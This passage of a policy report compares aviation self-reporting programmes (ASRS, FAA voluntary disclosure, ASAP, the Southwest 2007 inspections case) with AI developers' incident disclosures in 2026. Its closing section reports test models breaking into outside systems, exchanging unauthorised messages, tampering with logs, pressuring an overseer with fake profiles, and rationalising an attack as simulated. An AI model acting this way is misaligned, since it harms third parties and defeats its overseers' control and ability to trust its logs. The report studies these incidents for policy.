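John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases and found causes besides immunity. In about 28% of the cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within 45 days. In another 40%, he found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's managers also studied 175 cases in which the FAA had asked about an incident and a report existed. In 21 of these, the waiver didn't apply (for example, because the violation was deliberate), but FAA staff seem not to have known that they could proceed.

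The president of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, said that nobody would provide detailed information and then "have the FAA build a case against him". He had misread the plan, since the FAA still wouldn't have seen the reports. But Burton asked Bond whether he could safely assume that ordinary pilots would understand this. Believing that a report will be used as evidence deters a pilot from filing it just as much when the belief is wrong.

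After a congressional hearing in April, Bond agreed to work out a compromise with the system's advisory committee, and new terms took effect that summer. The FAA has since relaxed two of them.

| | 1976 | 1979 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who avoids a sanction | Everyone involved, if anyone reported | Only those who prove they reported | Same as 1979 |
| What the FAA does if a report exists | Drops the case | Investigates and may find a violation | Same as 1979 |
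| Deadline | 5 days, or 15 if NASA had notice within 5 | 10 days from the violation | 10 days from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known |
| Effect of earlier violations | None | No waiver after any violation since 1975 | No waiver after a violation in the past five years |

The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations, which strengthened the protection of anonymity while the immunity narrowed.

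Reports to NASA rose from more than 5,000 a year before the change to over 100,000 now, despite fears that reporting would collapse. Some of that growth may come from the new terms, because two pilots who make a mistake together now have to file separately to protect themselves. Still, the system did not need immunity for everyone in the cockpit. The growth does not show whether the system could have survived Bond's original plan, which had no waiver at all.

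### Fifty years of reports

NASA's running totals imply that the system passed one million reports around 2012, and by April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million. The last annual rate in this table comes from AIN (2025), an aviation news service, and the others come from NASA's briefing.

| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| First years | about 400 |
| 2017 (94,302 in the year) | about 7,900 |
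| 2019 (107,879) | about 9,000 |
| 2020 (65,656) | about 5,500 |
| 2023 (106,087) | about 8,800 |
| 2025, to the summer | about 11,000 |

The mix of people who report has also changed. In the late 1970s controllers filed 44.5% of reports, nearly as many as pilots. In February 2026 they filed 266 of 8,846, or 3%, while airline and air taxi pilots filed more than half. Controllers now have their own reporting programme, so the drop does not necessarily mean that they have become less candid or make far fewer mistakes.

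The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management. NASA had received about 1.8 million reports by then.

The share of reports that involve no violation is unknown because NASA didn't screen reports for violations. Supporters said in 1979 that only about 3% of some 5,500 reports a year concerned enforcement matters, and Eisenbraun takes this to mean that the other 97% had nothing to do with violations. But the 3% seems to come from the 175 cases in which the FAA was asking about an incident that someone had also reported. The 97% would therefore include any report in which a pilot confessed to a violation that the FAA had never noticed.

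NASA credits the reports with contributing to several changes in how airlines fly. One is the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars crews from conversation and tasks unrelated to flying during critical parts of a flight, such as takeoff and landing. Another is crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and to question one another's decisions. NASA says its reports had "considerable" input into the cockpit rule, which seems fair, because regulators also had accident investigations to draw on. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

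The effects of alerts are smaller but easier to trace. In 2023, after NASA passed on a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. Its briefing describes several successes like the one at Los Angeles but doesn't give the share of alerts that led to a correction.

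### What anonymous reports can't tell us

Some people file only to protect themselves, as the FAA acknowledges on its page about the ASRS database, though it believes this is becoming the exception. NASA's anniversary newsletter encourages filing with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" A selfish motive does less damage here than it would in a disclosure to a regulator, because the FAA doesn't read the narrative and the strip is proof only that the pilot filed. A pilot gains no extra protection by slanting the account, so even a report filed purely for self-protection may be honest. The main drawback of such filings is the time analysts spend on events of little interest.

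A more serious weakness is that nobody investigates most of the reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate them. People can be wrong about what they saw, even when they have no reason to lie. The FAA notes that when aircraft drop in turbulence, senior pilots' estimates of how far they fell often differ considerably from what the flight recorder measured. An investigator could check the recorder if the report named the flight, but NASA removes that information to protect the crew.

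Like the EPA's disclosure counts, the reports can't show how often something happens, because people file voluntarily, and awareness of the system and motives for using it differ between groups. The FAA therefore advises against using the data for trends or distributions, and recommends it for identifying hazards to investigate further.

Reagan National Airport in Washington shows how large the gap can be. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found 33 reports in the ASRS database of close calls there between aeroplanes and helicopters from 1988 to 2024, fewer than one a year. In radar data from 2018 to early 2025, a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing aeroplane an average of 5.6 times a month. Not all of these encounters were alarming, because pilots who can see each other may pass that close without thinking it worth reporting.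 The database also leaves out reports that analysts didn't select. Even so, anyone judging the danger from the number of reports would have badly underestimated it.

### The warnings before the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a path called Route 4, and the jet was approaching runway 33. A helicopter over the river's eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to that runway. Farther from the bank, the gap was even smaller.

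Christie (2025), in *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, describes an ABC News search that found at least 15 ASRS reports about this danger. Flight crews called the situation "an accident waiting to happen" in both 1991 and 1993. In 2015, the crew of a regional jet had to dodge a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground after controllers switched the jet to runway 33, as they later did with the jet that crashed. In April 2024, a captain passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that air traffic control hadn't mentioned, and asked for better separation between airplanes and helicopters.

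ASRS was one of several voluntary programmes that received such reports.

| Programme | Period | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | The public |
| Airline employees' reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and an industry data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
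| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | The Army |

Some of these reports may describe the same events. Controllers also filed 90 mandatory reports of close calls from 2013 to 2024. The NTSB concluded that people had reported an average of more than one close call a month in the four years before the collision.

The reports had some effect at the airport. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later accident, tower controllers set up a working group on helicopter traffic. The NTSB found some evidence that the tower used safety reports to identify danger spots, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The group proposed moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport, but the FAA's air traffic organisation didn't adopt the proposal, and group members could not recall the organisation's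 managers explaining why. The FAA also refused to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart, because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

The same organisation had access to ASRS and most of the other data, but did not identify the risk of a collision. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and its staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. A manager responsible for the region told investigators that reviewers didn't normally search for voluntary reports. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

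In fairness to the analysts, some of the data did not suggest an unusual risk at Reagan National. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system doesn't give these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the figure excludes the last part of the approach, where the helicopters were closest.

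The ASRS reports could have helped with this, because pilots and controllers had described helicopters flying too high, controllers failing to warn pilots about traffic, and one controller handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. The NTSB found similar problems when it investigated the crash. The radar data showed how often aircraft came close to colliding, and the ASRS narratives explained how a collision might happen. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the information came from a voluntary reporting system "that FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal.

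NASA could not have moved the route itself. According to its briefing, ASRS has no direct authority to correct safety problems and depends on the cooperation of others. People trust NASA with reports partly because it has no power to punish them, but it also has no power to make the FAA act. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) also reports that the NTSB found staff in the air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Confidential reporting may protect controllers from retaliation, but it can't make managers act on the problems they report.

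Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures after it found out. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in such events promptly, and create a public database of close encounters with an objective definition of what counts as one. ASRS is poorly suited to either task because it removes the identities of those involved and collects only the reports people choose to send.

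The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the crash. In October 2026 it issued an order protecting certain safety information shared by industry groups, to encourage more voluntary reports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). At Reagan National, though, people had been willing to report. In November 2026 a National Academies study found that hazardous gaps that had contributed to the collision still existed near the airport (Daleo, 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*). One unresolved problem was a conflict over the altitude requirements for routes (AIN, 2026, *Task Group*).

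## Company self-disclosure to the FAA and the Southwest Airlines case

NASA's system protects individuals such as pilots and mechanics, but not the airlines that employ them. An airline that finds it has missed a safety inspection can use the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which waives civil penalties for companies that report and fix their own violations. The airline discloses the violation to the agency that certifies it and can fine it. An AI developer that finds misalignment is more like the airline than the pilot, because the failure is the company's own and its managers decide whether to report it.

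### What the airline must do

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets out the current terms. Airlines, repair stations and flight schools can use the programme if they meet five conditions.

1. The company tells the FAA within 24 hours of detecting an apparent violation, and before the FAA learns of it in some other way.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
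3. The violation does not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to operate.
4. The company acted immediately to stop the conduct, in a way that satisfies the FAA.
5. The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" to prevent a repeat, with a schedule and a follow-up self-audit.

Suppose an airline discovers that one of its aircraft is overdue for a mandatory inspection. It grounds the aircraft and notifies its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees that part of its business. The inspector can accept the disclosure, reject it or send it back for more detail, but can accept it only if the manager of the inspector's office agrees. The airline then normally has ten business days to submit a written report that identifies the root causes and explains why the violation was neither reckless nor intentional. Once the inspector approves the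 proposed fix, the airline carries it out while the FAA monitors progress. Finally, the airline conducts the self-audit, and the inspector and the manager both sign off.

If all this goes well, the FAA takes no action against the airline. The terms in force in 2007 were slightly harsher, because the airline still received a letter of correction. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), the agency has since dropped such letters from its online system and, in 2015, stopped copying disclosures into its enforcement database.

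The FAA gives a company much less time to report than the EPA's 21 days, but it doesn't collect an economic-benefit penalty, so an airline keeps whatever it saved by skipping an inspection. The EPA usually gives a company 60 days to correct a violation, whereas the FAA requires an airline to stop the violation at once but allows it longer to fix the underlying problem. Stopping may cost an airline more than any fine, because a grounded aircraft earns nothing. An AI developer might face a similar cost if it had to withdraw a model.

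Disclosure also carries some risk. If the FAA rejects a report because it doesn't meet the conditions, it can use the entire report as evidence against the company. The agency decides case by case whether to accept reports of repeat violations. A 2012 law also requires it to confirm that no inspector or earlier disclosure has already revealed a violation with the same root causes.

### The programme for employees

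The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) lets an airline's employees report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. The airline, the union and the FAA sign an agreement to set up the program, and each appoints a member to a committee that reviews the reports. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what corrective action to recommend. If its members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

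An employee gets the most protection if the report is the only source of information about the event. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes rules under which the FAA closed such a case with no action and the airline could not use the report for discipline. If the FAA or the airline had other evidence, the employee could receive a warning notice or have to do extra training.

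An employee's ASAP report may also reveal a violation by the airline. The FAA can still accept the airline's own disclosure, even though the agency first heard of the problem through the employee's report. Without this exception, an airline would have a reason to discourage its staff from reporting.

### How much airlines use the company programme

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA’s Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014) reports that 98% of the carriers operating under the main airline rules have used the FAA's voluntary disclosure program. Ten airlines in its sample made 1,335 disclosures in just under five years, or about 28 a year each. The sampling method favoured airlines with many disclosures, so the average airline probably made fewer.

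The most common subjects were documentation errors, late inspections and mistakes in maintenance work. No category made up more than 209 of the 1,335 disclosures, so paperwork seems to dominate much less than it did among early disclosures to the EPA. This may be partly because the FAA waives the whole penalty, so an airline has no reason to hold back violations that saved it money. Airlines also have an assigned FAA inspector and employees who file their own reports, which makes hiding a serious violation riskier.

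### Southwest's disclosure in March 2007

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. In response, the FAA directed airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights. On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered it had missed these inspections on dozens of aircraft.

Calvin Scovel, then the Transportation Department's Inspector General, described the FAA's response to a House committee in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008). The day after its discovery, Southwest told the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance that as many as 100 aircraft might be overdue. FAA rules required the airline to ground them and the supervisor to make sure it did. Instead, the supervisor let them fly and encouraged Southwest to use the disclosure programme, which would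 spare it a penalty.

Southwest filed its formal disclosure on March 19. The disclosure listed 47 aircraft, later corrected to 46, and stated that the airline was complying with the directive again. But Southwest kept flying overdue aircraft until March 23. The aircraft made 1,451 flights after the airline first notified the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Southwest officials said they had the supervisor's verbal permission, and the supervisor later admitted knowing that the statement in the disclosure was false. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

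AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety* (2008) recounts how FAA inspector Bobby Boutris was checking maintenance at Chicago's Midway airport when he happened to see a mechanic repairing a crack in a Southwest aircraft. The aircraft was overdue for inspection and had flown the day before. Boutris later learned that his supervisor already knew about the overdue aircraft.

The disclosure failed several of the programme's conditions, but the supervisor accepted it and closed the case within weeks.

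| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt notice | Southwest told the supervisor the next day |
| No intentional violation | Southwest knew about the missed inspections when it made the last 1,451 flights |
| Immediate end to the violation | Aircraft kept flying until March 23 |
| Comprehensive fix | Southwest counselled its staff and planned to add one employee |

In its follow-up audit, Southwest blamed individual human error and concluded that the fix had worked. The airline then reported violations of safety directives five more times, including missed inspections under the same directive. It discovered one of these violations in March 2008 only because Scovel's staff had asked it to check its earlier figures. The FAA did not obtain the aircraft's registration numbers until November 2007, eight months after the disclosure, which made such a check harder for the agency.

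### Why the FAA went along

The supervisor told investigators that grounding the aircraft would have had "negative consequences for the FAA" politically. This concern probably influenced the supervisor more than a wish to encourage disclosure, since the programme's rules required Southwest to stop flying the aircraft.

There had been warnings about the supervisor's closeness to the airline. In 2005 the FAA looked into a case in which the supervisor had let Southwest file a violation as a voluntary disclosure even though an inspector had already found it. The reviewers called the disclosure questionable but saw no systemic problem. A year later, one of the supervisor's former inspectors joined Southwest two weeks after leaving the FAA and took charge of its disclosures and its compliance with safety directives.

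The FAA also did too little inspection of its own to notice that Southwest's system was failing. Every five years, it was supposed to review how the airline complied with directives, but it hadn't done so since 1999. Boutris or a colleague had raised concerns about the system as early as 2003, and the supervisor had blocked a wider review.

In April 2007 an FAA review team concluded that Southwest had knowingly flown aircraft that were not airworthy and that the supervisor had condoned it. The FAA moved the supervisor to another office, but it didn't open an enforcement case against the airline until November. It was harsher with one of the inspectors who had objected, taking away his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated. According to the office manager, the supervisor had indicated that the complaint came from a Southwest representative.

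The two inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and in February 2008 the House transportation committee asked Scovel to investigate. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, accused the FAA of a "cozy relationship" with the airlines, as AIN (2008) reported. Oberstar counted 117 aircraft in violation because he included 70 that were overdue for rudder system inspections. Southwest had disclosed the overdue rudder inspections separately, a day after it disclosed the fuselage case, and the same supervisor had accepted both disclosures.

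### The penalty and the reforms

On March 6, 2008, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty against Southwest for flying 46 aircraft on 59,791 flights without the inspections. Scovel's figure was 61,224. The difference is close to the 1,451 flights Southwest made after it notified the FAA, so the agency probably left those out of its count.

Southwest settled for $7.5 million, or about $125 a flight. The FAA said in an announcement carried by AviationPros that the amount could double if the airline failed to make specific safety improvements. The 13 improvements covered personnel, manuals, organisation and training (NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections*). An FAA spokeswoman told FlightGlobal that they went well beyond the minimum requirements.

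The FAA blamed "serious lapses on behalf of some individuals". The DOT Office of Inspector General disagreed in its *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), arguing that the same weak controls existed across the disclosure programme, so the FAA couldn't be sure that Southwest was the only case. The auditors had the better argument, because one official had been able to accept and close a disclosure without telling a manager, and that arrangement wasn't specific to Southwest.

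The auditors made eight recommendations, and the FAA agreed to carry out six. From May 2008 it required an office manager to approve both the acceptance and the closure of each disclosure, and a senior airline official to sign it. It also agreed to:

- instruct inspectors to check whether a proposed fix addresses the problem and to consider earlier reports
- bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had overseen
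- alert managers to overdue inspections
- send teams to review its own offices regularly
- reaffirm that it works for the flying public (a 2003 initiative had defined its customers as the companies and people seeking its services).

The FAA refused to rotate supervisors between airlines, because that would force families to move and cost at least $12 million a year. It also resisted setting up an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns, and pointed to a new internal reporting system instead. The auditors called this answer unacceptable. By 2014, the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation was investigating such concerns under the 2012 law, according to the agency's *2014 Annual Report* (2021).

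Requiring a manager's signature would make it harder for one friendly supervisor to excuse an airline. But it might not have exposed Southwest's false statement, because the first review still relies largely on what the company submits. To catch the falsehood, someone would have had to check whether the aircraft were on the ground.

### Weak checks on whether fixes worked

The auditors reviewed the company programme again in 2014. They examined a random sample of 110 disclosures from the ten airlines and interviewed 53 FAA inspectors.

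| What the auditors looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Disclosures with no details of an FAA inspection or follow-up | 77 of 110 |
| Disclosures without enough information to show that the fix was in place and working | 42 of 110 |
| FAA offices that did not routinely read the airlines' self-audits | 7 of 10 |
| Airlines that had not done the required self-audits | 3 of 10 |
| Airlines whose self-audits did not test whether the fix worked | 5 of 10 |

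The first figure may overstate the problem, because inspectors said they recorded their checks in other databases. But confidentiality rules barred those databases from including anything that identified a disclosure, so nobody could match a check to the violation it concerned. The rules were meant to encourage disclosure, but they also made it harder for the FAA to hold airlines to their commitments.

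Some of the missing checks had consequences. One airline disclosed that it had missed mandatory battery inspections that guard against an aircraft's total loss of electrical power. It promised to change its maintenance software to alert mechanics, but technical problems prevented the change, and the airline missed another inspection. Its FAA inspectors didn't know the fix was incomplete, even after the airline disclosed a second, similar violation.

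Inspectors at eight of the ten offices relied mainly on experience and memory to recognise repeat violations, although many offices had high staff turnover. A new inspector at one major airline accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

The FAA did not reply in writing before the auditors published their eight recommendations, but it has since adopted some of them. Companies now have to enter root causes in the online system, which had no field for them in 2014. A later audit of maintenance at American Airlines suggests that this change hasn't solved the problem. The Inspector General's office faulted how inspectors had handled root causes in 171 of 185 sampled cases, according to HSToday, a security news site. That audit covered violations in general, not only those the airline had disclosed.

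The FAA's separate disclosure programme for hazardous materials had the same weakness. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in 2015 that the FAA lacked the controls to ensure that airlines' fixes would prevent further violations. The FAA accepted eight of the office's nine recommendations in full.

The audits suggest that a disclosure scheme can attract many reports and still fail to prevent repeat violations. They don't show how often airlines broke their promises, because the FAA rarely kept the necessary records.

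### A fatal accident and the "amnesty" dispute

The 2009 audit of ASAP stemmed from a fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006. Two pilots were running an engine so that a mechanic could trace an oil leak, and the engine killed the mechanic. The pilots reported the accident through ASAP within 24 hours, and the committee accepted the report. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline. When another FAA inspector complained confidentially about the decision, the member passed the complaint to the airline and the union. The pilots received warning letters.

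The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents, as NASA does, because investigators will examine them anyway. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators, and that the committee could recommend changes sooner. The auditors answered that aviation professionals would know they had a duty to be candid with investigators. But pilots who fear for their careers may not fulfil that duty, so the FAA's argument has some force. The stronger objection is that the committee accepted the case before the FAA knew whether anyone had intentionally disregarded safety, which would have made the case ineligible.

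In the FAA's surveys, between 16% and 50% of respondents said people saw ASAP as an amnesty programme. These figures are shaky because one of the three surveys had only 12 participants. But some pilots thought the programme was too harsh and regarded extra training as punishment. Pilots at Delta, American, US Airways and Comair pulled out over disputes about what airlines could do after a report, and Delta's pilots stayed out for two years. A scheme that excuses people from punishment therefore needs agreement on what counts as punishment.

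### Data that inspectors can't use

One of the main arguments for these programmes is that they reveal patterns no single airline could see. The auditors found that the FAA was making little use of this advantage. In 2014 it still wasn't analysing company disclosures nationally, and a plan to do so had not yet been funded.

ASAP reports were harder still to analyse, because they stayed on the airlines' computers. One airline received 310 in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed only three resulting safety improvements and didn't describe the other reports. The auditors couldn't get the data to find out whether other committees had accepted reports of accidents. They recommended a central database. The FAA agreed, but pointed out that NASA's system and a newer data-sharing programme already allowed some analysis.

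By 2013 that newer programme held confidential safety data from 95% of airline operations. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA didn't let its inspectors use the data to oversee airlines, because it had agreed to protect the data. Many inspectors said that national trends would help them. The FAA may need this restriction to get the data, but it keeps some of the most useful evidence from the officials best placed to check an airline.

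### Who can see the information now

Federal law lets the FAA withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public if it first issues an order explaining why. The FAA protects company disclosures this way if they are correctly labeled. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected From* (2023) widened the protection for ASAP.

The order of October 28, 2026, extends this approach to the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership in which the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions look for hazards that affect more than one company. Ryan reports that the order generally exempts submissions from non-FAA members, including safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, from freedom-of-information requests. The protection can last indefinitely, though the FAA may publish de-identified or combined data. The order restricts public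 access and doesn't itself waive any penalties.

The protection doesn't cover information involving possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST) and Aerospace* (2025) defined recklessness as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. It also proposed to exclude deliberate violations and anything that showed a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That last phrase could, if read broadly, cover many of the ordinary mistakes the FAA wants people to report.

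The FAA argues for secrecy on the grounds that early reports may be incomplete or wrong, and that members who take part voluntarily would stop sharing them if the public could read them. This argument is more persuasive for unconfirmed hazards than for some of the other material the order covers, such as information about whether members have made the safety improvements the team recommended. Judging by the earlier audits, outside scrutiny would be most useful there.

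## What happened to AI developers that disclosed incidents in 2026

Airlines and chemical plants know roughly what treatment to expect when they report a violation. The AI developers that disclosed incidents in 2026 had no such assurance, and it was often unclear whether any law required them to report. Their experience gives some idea of the indirect harm a developer can suffer from disclosing when a regulator offers nothing in return.

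In each case, a developer or an outside lab was testing or training a model, and the model went beyond its task and acted on real systems. All dates in this table are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems | Between July 7 and 13 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
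| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | July 23–30 | After July 23 | July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24, from Australia's prime minister |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

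### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already stopped the intrusion. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, it had also reported the breach to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the source.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 16 without realising that its own models were responsible. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own network. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then connected the breach to the activity on its network.

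On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability to steal the answers. It disclosed this about a day after finding out. But Hugging Face and the police already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret.

On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller account that reflected worse on the company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the messages, and the tests resumed after repairs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a June alert hadn't stopped the tests either.

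OpenAI also withdrew the main model involved from research use and delayed some training runs.

### The outside investigation

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published a separate report the same day with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In July, METR had urged AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

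Investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than one or two, as previously thought, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents had tried to tamper with logs.

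The investigation had limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, so they gave less attention to the earlier warning signs. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions (reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Even so, the public learned more than it had from OpenAI's first disclosure.

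### State investigations and a lawsuit

Before either report came out, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency and accusing it of failing to test its technology responsibly. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises their case, which began with OpenAI "releasing" an experimental model, although OpenAI had said the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The coalition also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack.

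Alabama, one of the states in the coalition, then opened its own investigation. Its attorney general wanted to know whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe had broken consumer protection law, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The suit relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI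 calls the suit "completely without merit".

The plaintiff is an advocacy group, not Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI. OpenAI's quick contact with Hugging Face may have helped keep relations friendly, but it did not protect OpenAI from lawsuits by others.

### Anthropic searches its own records

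OpenAI's July 21 disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test transcripts for similar problems. It began the review on July 23 and published the results on July 30. In about 141,000 test runs, it found three incidents in which its models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and got into outside organisations' systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to the Inquirer's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*.

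The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* quotes a critic who found it odd that Anthropic was sharing this "only NOW". Anthropic said that OpenAI's case had led it to look, which fits the dates. If that is right, one company's disclosure led another to find incidents of its own.

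On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed a separate case involving Mythos 5 from a test it had run itself. According to the office of Rep. Casar, an agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

Greg Casar, a US congressman, led a letter on August 10 asking Anthropic for logs and details of its three incidents. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs or told him how often the models it used internally had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. It told him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, but he pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

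Casar also criticised Anthropic over what it had told him. The company had disclosed that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if its environment was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Casar called the disclosure "troubling". He cited OpenAI's technical report as a good example and asked whether Anthropic would publish one of comparable depth.

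Anthropic had already promised an independent review by METR. In September it published its own assessment of the incidents, which by then numbered four, and judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have noticed when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On June 19, while researching medical spending, the agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute. When that failed, it retrieved public and non-public data from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

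OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing what it described as billions of runs. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. By then it had published its technical report on Hugging Face.

OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia first saw it the following afternoon. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and said it had found no evidence that the AI agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

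Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public in a speech to the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth also reports that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

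OpenAI apologised. It admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The case has strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip

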